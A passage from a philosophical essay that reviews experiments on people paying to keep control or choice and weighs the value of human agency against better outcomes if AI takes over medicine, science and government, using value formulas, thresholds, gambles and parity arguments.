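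Suppose a student can win $20 by betting on either herself or her partner, and she gives herself a 60 percent chance of success and her partner 65 percent. By her estimates, betting on herself costs her a dollar in expected winnings. If participants had cared only about money, their beliefs would have led them to bet on themselves in 56.4 percent of the choices, but they did so in 64.9 percent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control.

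In an earlier version of the paper, with somewhat different figures, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) attributed about two-thirds of people's excess betting on themselves to overconfidence and one-third to the wish for control. Someone who ignored overconfidence would therefore have overestimated the wish for control by a factor of nearly three. The most common premium was zero, and some people preferred to bet on their partner even at a cost.

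The student took the quiz whichever bet she chose, so she could have bet on her partner and still achieved just as much. By betting on herself, she was paying to have her earnings depend on what she did, rather than paying for the achievement.

### Freedom, power and interference

A principal who keeps a decision determines her own payment, affects the agent's, and stops the agent from determining hers. Neri and Rommeswinkel distinguish these by whose preferences determine the result. You have freedom if your preferences determine what you get, and power if they determine what someone else gets. You suffer interference if someone else's preferences determine what you get.

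They used a card game, played by 244 students in Cologne, to test which of these three things people pay for. One player in each pair bid for the right to pick one of two cards. In a round with payments of 75 and 25 points, a player who won the right could be sure of 75. If she lost, her partner picked a card without knowing which one she preferred, so she would get 50 on average. The right was therefore worth 25 points to someone who didn't mind risk, and they used separate questions about lotteries to measure how much more it was worth to someone who did.

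In some rounds, the partner's payment was the same whichever card the winner picked, so winning gave her no power over her partner. In another version, the winner received a single card that always paid her the higher amount. She had nothing to choose, so apart from the money, winning only kept her partner from interfering.

On average, players valued the right at about 20 percent of the gap between the best and worst payments, on top of its value in money. With payments of 75 and 25, that is ten points, or about 80 euro cents. Dislike of interference best explained the behavior of 56 to 77 percent of players, depending on the version and the analysis. The evidence that players wanted freedom or power was weak.

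An AI that makes the laws may well impose its preferences on everyone, whereas an AI that finds a vaccine does not impose its preferences on the researchers, though it may end their chance of finding one. A person who mainly dislikes interference could therefore accept the AI's medicine but refuse to be governed by it, even if they place no value on achievement. Amodei publicly accepts the medicine and refuses the government.

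In *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), Freundt, Herz and Kopp used a simpler method to separate the value of choosing from the value of the results. Participants first made ten choices between two lotteries, while a program adjusted one of them to estimate when each person would find the two equally good. They then said, at various prices, whether they would choose between those lotteries themselves or let a stranger choose for them. Someone who cared only about results would never pay to choose between two things they liked equally.

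Of 1,422 online participants, 53.8 percent would pay to choose, 27.1 percent would pay to have a stranger choose, and 19.1 percent would pay for neither. Across all participants, choosing was worth an average of 5 percent of the lottery's expected payout. Those who wanted to choose would give up an average of 14 percent to do so, and those who wanted a stranger to choose would give up an average of 9 percent.

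The program seems to have estimated accurately when participants were indifferent between two lotteries. When 743 participants later had to pick one of their two lotteries, they split almost evenly. Freundt and colleagues point out, however, that their experiment cannot show whether people who pay to choose want to choose or dislike leaving things to chance.

In another version, participants could hand the decision to a coin toss instead of a person. The average premium fell by half, though 46.7 percent would still pay to choose. This suggests that people paid much of the premium in the main experiment to keep another person from choosing for them, which fits Neri and Rommeswinkel's result. A capable AI differs from both a coin and a stranger, and how much people would pay to keep a decision from it may depend on which they think it resembles more.

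### Work that nobody has to do

Choosing a lottery takes a few seconds, so these premiums are weak evidence about the value of twenty years of research. Experiments on effort are more relevant. In 2012 Michael Norton, Daniel Mochon and Dan Ariely described the "IKEA effect", named after the seller of self-assembly furniture. In one experiment with 52 students, those who assembled a plain storage box bid an average of 78 cents for it, while those given the same box ready-made bid an average of 48 cents.

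In another experiment, people folded paper animals. They bid almost as much for their own clumsy work as other people bid for an expert's. They expected others to value their work as highly as they did, but other people bid very little for it. People therefore value their own work partly because they overestimate its quality, much as they may want to bet on themselves partly because they overestimate their ability.

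The effect disappeared when people had to take apart what they had built or stop before finishing. This counts against Bradford's suggestion that most of an achievement's value lies in the attempt, because people who had made most of the effort did not value the box more. But the bids measured only how much people valued the box, and a person can think her effort was worthwhile without wanting an unfinished box.

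Effort also makes things less attractive, as the work on effort discounting showed. People avoid effort yet value some things because of it, which Inzlicht and colleagues call the effort paradox. One explanation they discuss is that when hard work has repeatedly led to rewards, the work itself begins to feel rewarding. A virologist with a long career might then enjoy difficult research partly because it used to produce cures. She could keep enjoying it after her research was no longer needed, but students who began after AI took over the research might never come to enjoy it.

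Some animals also work for food they could get without working. In 1963 the psychologist Glen Jensen gave 200 rats a dish of free food pellets and a lever that supplied the same pellets. Many of them got part of their meal from the lever, and those with more practice pressing it used it more. Researchers have since found similar behavior in many species, though 17 pet cats in a 2021 study preferred the free food.

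Rats don't work to win esteem or because they were taught that labour is dignified. If people's liking for effort has similar roots, it cannot be entirely a product of the social pressures that Crisp and Russell described. But habit could explain much of what the rats did. Another explanation is that an animal that keeps trying a lever learns whether it still works, which could save its life if the dish were ever empty. Animals' preference for working for food they could have for free is real, but it tends to weaken when they are hungrier or the work is harder.

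### Handing tasks to AI

Unlike an anonymous partner, an AI may plainly be better at the task. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast students' test scores with the help of a statistical model that usually forecast better than they did. In one experiment, fewer than half chose to rely on the model when they could not alter its forecasts, but about two-thirds did when they could alter each one, even if only by up to two points on a hundred-point scale.

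*Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* suggests that people in such experiments want authorship of the result. They may instead expect to correct the model's worst mistakes, but this seems unlikely. If people do want authorship, they seem content with very little of it. A virologist who could adjust one detail of an AI's vaccine might be happier to use it, but on Danaher and Nyholm's account she could take hardly any credit for the achievement.

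People's willingness to delegate also varies from task to task. Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI. Each considered nine everyday tasks from a set of 45, such as booking travel or coping with distress, and said how much of each an AI should do if it could do the whole task. They wanted the AI to do everything in 15.0 percent of answers, nothing in 16.0 percent, and part of the task in the rest.

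People were most willing to hand over travel and communication and least willing to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 31.8 percent of answers were "none". In their own words, people often described having the AI do most of the work while they kept the final say. One person wanted the AI to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes".

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how worried people were that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if an AI could fully perform the task. Those who worried more wanted less automation, but the association was weak. With other factors held constant, the most worried people wanted about 0.3 points less automation than the least worried on a scale from 0 to 4, while those who trusted the AI most wanted about 1.9 points more than those who trusted it least. These are correlations, and someone who wants to hand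 a task over may persuade herself that the AI is trustworthy. Still, they suggest that people are reluctant more because they doubt how well an AI will do a task than because they feel they would lose something by not doing it.

Workers show a similar reluctance in their jobs. Wheeler and colleagues cite an audit by Shao and colleagues of 844 tasks in 104 American occupations. For nearly half of the tasks, workers wanted more human agency than experts considered technically necessary. But workers may want a part in the work for reasons other than necessity, such as fear of losing their jobs.

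The survey by Wheeler and colleagues does not measure how much worse a result people would accept to stay in control, because its question leaves out whether the AI would do the task better or worse than they would. A more useful question would specify that the AI succeeds 5, 20 or 50 percent more often and ask at what point people would hand the task over. It would also need to specify who bears the consequences of failure. In the experiments, people paid for control mainly out of their own earnings, whereas in the vaccine case any harm from researchers keeping control would fall on children.

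### Prices and values

Most of these estimates involve small sums. The 5 percent average in the online experiment came to less than seven pence. We cannot infer that people would give up 5 percent of their health or income to keep choosing for themselves, or that they would refuse to give up more. The principals' premium grew with the stakes, but the animals became less willing to work as they got hungrier, so we cannot be sure whether these estimates are too high or too low when more is at stake.

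Paying for something also does not show that it is good for the buyer, as smokers who buy cigarettes illustrate. An objective-list theorist who thinks self-direction benefits people could say that the 27.1 percent who paid to avoid choosing gave up something valuable. A hedonist could say that those who paid to choose wasted their money unless they enjoyed choosing.

The evidence bears much more directly on desire theories, because it is evidence of what people want. Many people want to choose for themselves even when choosing brings no better result. On these theories, an AI that took such choices away would leave those people worse off in that respect, but it would benefit people who would pay to avoid choosing. A desire theorist should therefore prefer an arrangement that lets each person decide how much to delegate.

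Desire theorists who care about what people would want if fully informed have to exclude the part of the desire to act for oneself that rests on mistakes, such as overconfidence. They also have to ask whether the desire would last. In *A Cross-Country Study of Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, Freundt and Herz found a preference for making one's own choices in large samples from nine countries, but its strength differed starkly between them. Within countries, it was stronger among people who valued self-reliance. If upbringing explains some of these differences, people who grew up in the AI-made world might care less about choosing than people do now.

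In all these experiments, people paid to take part in something themselves, as Ben might have paid to find the vaccine. None of the experiments let people pay to have another human do something instead of a machine, as Chloe might. The coin toss experiment comes closest. People would pay about twice as much to avoid having a stranger make a decision as to avoid having a coin toss settle it, so on average they seem to have preferred the coin to another human when their own money was involved. Chloe could reply that she wants humans to cure diseases, and that this doesn't commit her to wanting them to pick her lottery tickets.

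## How much lost agency should count against better outcomes

Even if we knew exactly how much Chloe would give up to have humans cure a disease, we would not know how much a civilization ought to give up for the same thing. To work that out, we have to decide how human agency and good results combine into a total value.

Let *O* stand for the matched goods in a world, such as health, knowledge and justice (*M* in the original comparison). Let *A* now stand for human agency, on a scale from 0, where AI brings about all these goods, to 1, where humans do. The agency discount is how much less we value an outcome because humans did not bring it about. Its size depends on how *A* enters the total value.

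### Adding and multiplying

The simplest method is to add the value of human agency to the value of the outcome, *O*. The value of a world is then *V* = *O* + *wA*, where *A* runs from 0 (no human agency) to 1 (full human agency) and *w* is the value of full agency. This suits objective-list theorists, who can list achievement and self-direction alongside health and friendship. People who think only the outcome counts set *w* at 0.

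Agency could also multiply the value of the results, so that *V* = *O*(1 + *kA*). This comes close to Danaher's axiological catalyst, which makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse. Suppose that *w* is 25 and *k* is 0.25:

| Matched goods and agency | Adding: *O* + 25*A* | Multiplying: *O*(1 + 0.25*A*) |
|---|---|---|
| *O* = 100, *A* = 1 | 125 | 125 |
| *O* = 100, *A* = 0.6 | 115 | 115 |
| *O* = 100, *A* = 0 | 100 | 100 |
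| *O* = 1,000, *A* = 1 | 1,025 | 1,250 |
| *O* = 1,000, *A* = 0.6 | 1,015 | 1,150 |
| *O* = 1,000, *A* = 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When *O* is 100, both formulas give a fully human-made world a score of 125, and an AI-made world with no human agency needs an *O* of 125 to match it. When *O* is 1,000, the discount is still 25 if we add, or about 2 percent of the human-made world's total, but it is 250 if we multiply, again a fifth of the total. As civilization gets better, lost agency should therefore become a proportionally smaller concern for someone who adds, but not for someone who multiplies.

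If *O* is ten times larger because the world has ten times as many people, each of whom can achieve things and take part in government, then *w* should be ten times larger too, and the formulas agree again. They differ when the same number of people live much better lives. On Bradford's account, a researcher uses her will and reason as fully in a poor world as in a rich one, so the value of doing so should not grow with *O*, which is a reason to add. Terrible worlds, however, give us a reason to multiply. If *O* is −100, a world that humans made terrible scores −75 if we add and −125 if we multiply, and it is odd to count a disaster as less bad because people caused it themselves.

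Most realistic futures fall between the extremes. If human agency (*A*) is 0.6 and the quality of the outcome (*O*) is 100, both formulas give a total value of 115. If AI then reduces human agency, it can make up for the loss by raising *O* to 110 under the additive formula, or to about 109 under the multiplicative one. When *O* is 1,000, the same reduction in agency lowers total value by 10 under the additive formula and by 100 under the multiplicative one.

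A figure like 0.6 also doesn't show how agency is distributed. It could mean that everyone has 60 percent of a full share, or that 60 percent of people have a full share and the rest have none. The formulas treat these worlds alike, though the people with no share would probably object.

### Losses that nothing can make up for

If we add or multiply in this way, a large enough increase in *O* can make up for any loss of agency. Some people deny that this is always possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes two stronger relations between values, from the philosopher James Griffin. One value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it is worth more than any amount of the other. Two values are discontinuous if one is worth more than any amount of the other only when there is enough of it.

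If agency takes strict priority over results, we should rank worlds by *A* and use *O* only to break ties. This implies that a miserable world where *A* is 0.51 is better than a magnificent one where *A* is 0.50. It also implies that leaving a disease uncured forever is better than letting an AI do one more laboratory test. Quezon's preference for a government run like hell by Filipinos sounds like strict priority for agency, but he was surely not committed to these conclusions.

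A discontinuity would instead give us a threshold. For example, any decent world where *A* is at least 0.2 might be better than any world where *A* is lower, however high its *O*. Raz's view of autonomy is a natural model, because he asks for an adequate range of options rather than as many as possible. Someone who insists that a society keep its power to govern itself, but doesn't mind how much else it automates, may also have a threshold in mind.

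Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, give the example of someone who holds that no amount of trivial pleasure can outweigh the loss of their autonomy. Griffin thought that fifty years of very good life, including the chance to accomplish something, could outrank any number of years barely worth living. These claims are attractive partly because the alternatives are so poor. The AI-made world offers health, friendship and knowledge, not just trivial pleasures, so one could accept both claims and still think that enough of what it offers makes up for lost agency.

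Arrhenius and Rabinowicz also prove a result that makes thresholds harder to defend. Suppose that enough years of civilization with full human agency are better than any number of years with none. Suppose also that *A* falls from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.01 across a series of civilizations, perhaps because each automates a few more offices than the one before. Then for at least one pair of neighbours in the series, say those with *A* at 0.43 and 0.42, enough years of the first must be better than any number of years of the second, even though the two differ only by a few automated offices.

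Although one can take this as a reason to reject thresholds, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out that the difference between the neighbours need not be dramatic if extra years add less and less value. Suppose the total value of years in one civilization approaches a ceiling of 101, while the total for its neighbour approaches 100. Enough years of the first will then be worth more than any number of years of the second, although the first is only slightly better. This defence of the threshold works only if a good year is worth less when there have already been many others. That is hard to accept when the years belong to different people, since a child's life is not worth less because other children before her had good lives.

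### What nineteen years of waiting would cost

So far the results have arrived at the same time in both worlds, but in the vaccine case the AI is 19 years faster. If the disease kills a million people a year, waiting for the humans means 19 million more deaths.

Suppose 5,000 researchers work on the vaccine for twenty years, a total of 100,000 years of research, and each person who dies loses sixty years of life. Those who die then lose 1.14 billion years of life, or 11,400 for every year of research. Even if finding a vaccine is the best thing a person can do with her life, a year spent on it is not worth 11,400 years of other people's lives.

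This is consistent with the figures above, where full human agency was worth a quarter as much as all the matched goods together, because the vaccine researchers have only a tiny part of the world's agency. In a world of 8 billion people, a million deaths a year remove 60 million years of life for every 8 billion that people live, or 0.75 percent. If *O* is 100 and falls in proportion, the disease lowers *O* by about 0.75 units a year. With *w* at 25, the research would have to contain one thirty-third of all human agency to be worth that much. The researchers are one person in 1.6 million, so even if each of them had a thousand times the average person's agency, their share would be far below one thirty-third.

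It also matters who bears the loss. A mathematician who refuses to look at an AI's proof gives up only her own time. An adult can perhaps agree to wait for a vaccine developed by humans, although they may become infected and pass the disease on to someone who did not agree. Parents cannot usually make such a choice for a child, and courts in several countries have ordered blood transfusions for children whose parents refused them on religious grounds. Researchers may not let a child die for the sake of their careers if even parents may not do so for their deepest beliefs.

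A parliament might claim more authority than a parent to accept some deaths in return for other goods, as governments already do when they allow people to drive. But drivers share both the convenience and the danger, whereas delaying a vaccine would endanger children so that a few thousand researchers could achieve something. Self-government is more like driving, because all citizens can help make the laws and all of them suffer if the laws are worse. A majority could reasonably accept somewhat worse laws in order to make the laws themselves, though probably not if the harm fell mainly on a minority who had voted for the AI.

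In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers delay on a larger scale. He notes that 170,000 people die every day, and compares building superintelligence to having risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He weighs the lives it could save against the danger that AI kills everyone, but we can use his simplest model to weigh those lives against the loss of human achievement instead.

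In the model, people have an average of forty years left to live. They would have about 1,400 if superintelligence reduced everyone's risk of dying to that of a healthy twenty-year-old. If we ignore the danger and assume that every year after the change is worth less because AI does everything important, people now alive would still gain as long as each of those years was worth more than 40/1,400, or about 3 percent, of an ordinary year. If AI added only twenty years to their lives, each year would have to be worth more than 40/60, or two-thirds, of an ordinary one. People would gain in both cases if the loss of agency made each year worth a fifth less.

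A participant in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* acknowledges that ordinary people care about things that a count of life-years leaves out, such as living in a world they understand. We could account for these concerns by further lowering the value assigned to each year, but someone would have to care about them enormously to prefer forty years to 1,400.

### Testing the discount with a gamble

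The figure of 25 for *w* was invented, and it is hard to know what a sensible figure would be. In an essay in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill suggest a way to make such numbers meaningful. They give human extinction a value of 0 and one of the best futures humanity could achieve a value of 1. To find the value of any other future, we compare getting it for certain with a gamble between the future valued at 1 and extinction. If the two options are equally good when the gamble has a 70 percent chance of avoiding extinction, the other future has a value of 0.7.

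Suppose the human-made world is the best future. On the earlier figures, it scores 125 and the AI-made world scores 100, so the AI-made world has a value of 0.8. Anyone who accepts those figures must think that getting the AI-made world for certain is only as good as an 80 percent chance of the human-made world and a 20 percent chance that everyone dies. Few people who say they would prefer the human-made world mean that they prefer it anywhere near this strongly. If someone would not accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction to get the human-made world instead, their *w* is at most about 1.

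They might instead refuse the gamble because it seems wrong to risk other people's lives, whatever the prize. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore separate which prospect is better from which one we may choose. We can imagine that nature decides and ask which prospect we would hope to face.

Extinction may also be so frightening that it distorts people's answers, so we could use a milder bad outcome, such as the world staying as it is today. Suppose today's world scores 50, the AI-made world 100 and the human-made world 125. The AI-made world is then as good as a gamble with a two-thirds chance of the human-made world and a one-third chance of staying where we are. The discount is still 25 units, but people may find it easier to say whether they would accept these odds. Whether the AI-made world counts as "20 percent worse" depends on which outcome we set as zero.

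The gamble is especially damaging to strict priority. Someone who puts any increase in expected agency first must prefer a one-in-a-billion chance of the human-made world, with extinction otherwise, to a guaranteed flourishing AI-made world. Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale requires some probability that makes the two prospects equally good, and under strict priority there is none, so the view can't be placed on the scale. Most people would take this as a reason to reject strict priority rather than the scale.

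### If agency is one factor among many

Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. A future could then do well on nearly every factor and still be nearly worthless. In their example, six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. The average is 0.78, but the single low score reduces the product to 0.021.

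In a simple version of the model, each factor is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. Each factor averages one half, but the expected product halves with every added factor, so with five factors it is about 0.03. This is one of their reasons for thinking that a future could seem wonderful and yet miss most of what was possible.

If human agency is one of these factors and its score is 0, the AI-made world is worth nothing, however healthy and happy its people are. This is a much more extreme view than *O*(1 + *kA*), which also multiplies by an agency factor, but one that can't fall below 1. With *k* at 0.25, losing all human agency removes at most a fifth of a world's value.

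It is hard to believe that good outcomes lose all their value when humans did not bring them about. A baby's happiness is good even though she has achieved nothing and governs nothing. People in the AI-made world also choose their friends, work and religion, so their future would not be worthless even if a future without any individual autonomy would be. They have no part in producing the matched goods, but the product model gives no reason to treat that as essential. MacAskill says in a footnote that the essays do not discuss whether a great future has to come about through a good process.

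### When neither world is better

Perhaps we cannot find the right value for *w* because there isn't one. Raz compares a successful career as a lawyer with a successful career as a clarinettist. Neither seems better than the other. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it doesn't seem to be. Raz concludes that the two careers are incomparable.

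The same argument applies to the two worlds. Suppose we cannot say whether a human-made world with an *O* of 100 is better or worse than an AI-made world with an *O* of 130. If they were equal, raising the AI-made world's *O* to 131 would make it better than the human-made one. Many people would find the choice just as hard after that change, which suggests that the two worlds were not equal.

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks such things can still be compared. In her example, Mozart and Michelangelo were creative in such different ways that neither was more creative than the other, and they were not exactly equal either. She calls them "on a par". To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors, starting with Michelangelo, in which each is slightly less creative than the last and the final one is plainly less creative than Mozart. We can compare Mozart with the final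 sculptor, and she argues that one small improvement cannot make comparison impossible, so we can also compare Mozart with Michelangelo. *Incommensurability and Intransitivity in Longtermism* applies her idea to whole futures.

On this view, *w* is a range. If the human-made world with an *O* of 100 is on a par with every AI-made world whose *O* is between 110 and 180, then *w* lies somewhere from 10 to 80, and no figure in that range is more correct than another. If the AI-made world's *O* is below 110 or above 180, one world is better than the other. Other philosophers, including John Broome, think these cases are vague rather than on a par, as when nobody can say whether a man with thinning hair is bald. That would give much the same range for *w*.

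Within the range, we could reasonably choose either world, but we should not keep changing our minds. A society might exchange its human-made world with an *O* of 100 for an AI-made one with 130, and later exchange that for a human-made one with 95. Each exchange is between worlds on a par, but the society ends up worse off than when it started. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chang answers that people can create new reasons by committing themselves to one option. A lawyer who has committed herself to the law has a reason to stay that she did not have before.

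Raz also thinks that refusing to put a price on something can be part of valuing it. Most people would be insulted by an offer of money to leave their spouse for a month, and he thinks someone who saw companionship as exchangeable for money would be incapable of companionship. A citizen might feel similarly insulted by an offer of better services in return for her vote. This explains why people resist the idea of a *w*. But Raz doesn't conclude that companionship is worth more than any sum of money, and someone who refuses to weigh self-government against other goods has not shown that it is worth more than any number of lives. Parity doesn't support delaying the vaccine either, because 19 million deaths are far outside any plausible range.

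### Uncertainty about the right theory

Most people who think about these questions will remain unsure whether human agency has any value of its own. One way to handle this uncertainty is to average the possible values of *w*, weighted by how likely you think each one is. Suppose you think there is a 60 percent chance that *w* is 0, a 30 percent chance that it is 25 and a 10 percent chance that it is 100. The average is 17.5, and more than half of it comes from the view you find least likely. If you also gave strict priority a 1 percent chance, it alone would determine the result, since it implies that no finite *w* is high enough. Anyone who averages therefore needs a way to keep the most extreme view from always deciding the answer.

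Averaging also assumes that different theories measure value in the same units. Suppose you are equally confident in hedonism and in the additive formula with *w* at 25, and have to choose between a human-made world with an *O* of 100 and an AI-made world with 112. The AI-made world is better by 12 units on hedonism, and the human-made world is better by 13 on the additive formula, so averaging narrowly favors the human-made world. But it isn't clear that a unit means the same in both theories. We could instead treat the difference between extinction and the better of the two worlds as equal in both. Hedonism's 12 units are then 10.7 percent of that difference, and the additive formula's 13 units are only 10.4 percent, so averaging favors the AI-made world.

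Moorhouse and MacAskill find a larger version of the same problem. They compare a cautious option, which has a 90 percent chance of a pleasant but limited future, with an ambitious one, which has a 70 percent chance of a near-best future and a 10 percent chance of a terrible one. Which option is better depends on how they put the theories on a common scale, and they don't think anyone has settled how to do this.

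Uncertainty matters less when the choice is not close. People don't need a common scale for agency and outcomes to conclude that the vaccine should not be delayed, unless they take seriously the view that agency has strict priority.

### A loss that never ends

A delay in finding a vaccine ends when someone finds it, but people who hand over medicine, science and government to AI may never regain control of them. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord offers a way to compare temporary and permanent effects by drawing humanity's value at each moment as a curve. The total value of the future is the area under that curve.

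The best numerical argument for keeping humans in charge is that a small loss of agency can outweigh a large gain if it lasts much longer. Suppose AI makes the world better by 50 units a year for nineteen years, after which humans would have reached the same point without it. The gain is 950 units. If the world also loses 25 units a year in human agency for the next ten thousand years, the loss is 250,000. Even a loss of 0.1 units a year would total 1,000, which is more than the gain.

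This assumes that humans would catch up. If AI permanently produces better results than people could, its advantage also lasts ten thousand years, and a gain of 30 units a year outweighs a loss of 25 whether the future is long or short. If AI brings all later progress forward, the value of doing so depends on whether it also brings forward humanity's end, as Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* explains. If humanity ends on a fixed date, reaching every stage nineteen years sooner adds nineteen years at the last and perhaps best stage, but there are no extra years if the end also comes nineteen years sooner.

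Some losses of agency do not last. Researchers can lose the chance to be the first to find a given vaccine only once, so that loss does not recur every year. If humans have no part in medicine at all, that loss does recur, but it ends if a later generation takes the work back.

The sum also assumes that we can assign value to particular years, as Ord's method requires. Someone who values humanity's authorship of its history may value that history as a whole, in which later people benefit from what earlier people struggled to build. Such a history may not be twice as valuable if it lasts twice as long. Bostrom's calculation has a different limit, since it counts only people alive now. Someone who accepts that restriction has little reason to care what people ten thousand years from now will lack.

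We should count the inability to take power back from an AI as part of the yearly loss of agency, and not add a further penalty for permanence. Every generation inherits decisions it had no part in, so later generations' main complaint would be that they could not undo the decision to give the AI power. If they could undo it, and chose each time to leave the AI in place, they would be exercising some authorship over their civilization, so *A* would be above 0 and the yearly loss would be smaller.

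### Dividing the work

A society could choose different values of *A* for different tasks. It could let AI handle urgent needs, such as curing diseases and predicting earthquakes, and leave work to humans where slower or worse results do little harm. Amodei similarly distinguishes designing a cancer drug from governing a country.

This arrangement is more attractive if agency has diminishing returns, so that each additional bit is worth less than the one before. Suppose that *V* = *O* + 25√*A*. Reducing *A* from 1 to 0.9 lowers *V* by 1.3 units, but reducing it from 0.1 to 0 lowers *V* by 7.9. A society should then hand over the work that AI improves most, and become more reluctant as less agency is left. With *A* at 0.6, it keeps 19.4 of the 25 units of value from agency, compared with 15 on the plain additive formula. If the same rule applies to each person's share, it is also better for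 everyone to have 60 percent of a full share than for 60 percent of people to have full shares and the rest none.

Some evidence suggests that agency has diminishing returns, since people in forecasting experiments were much happier to rely on a statistical model when they could adjust its answers slightly. But agency in government may work differently. Someone who agrees with Mill about the despot who keeps absolute power in reserve will think that the final say is worth more than all the minor decisions together, and that a parliament loses most of its agency as soon as it loses the final say.

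The line between urgent and other work is hard to draw. Mathematics may not seem urgent, but a theorem can help to design a drug. Courts and parliaments are the institutions people most want to keep running themselves, but a bad safety law can kill as many people as a late vaccine, and human judges may imprison innocent people whom an AI would have acquitted. If an AI decides which work is urgent, it also decides what work is left for people. If people decide, they need to know enough medicine and science to judge what they have handed over, and they may not learn it once AI does the work in those fields.

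If Hurka is right that it is better to produce a great good than to win a difficult game, a society that automates everything urgent may give up the most valuable human achievements. It could reduce this loss by reserving for humans important problems that can wait. Nobody dies if historians take another century to decipher an ancient script, and those who succeed will have discovered something nobody knew. But this works only if AI does not decipher the script first, or at least does not reveal the answer, and anyone who just wants to read the texts will have to wait.
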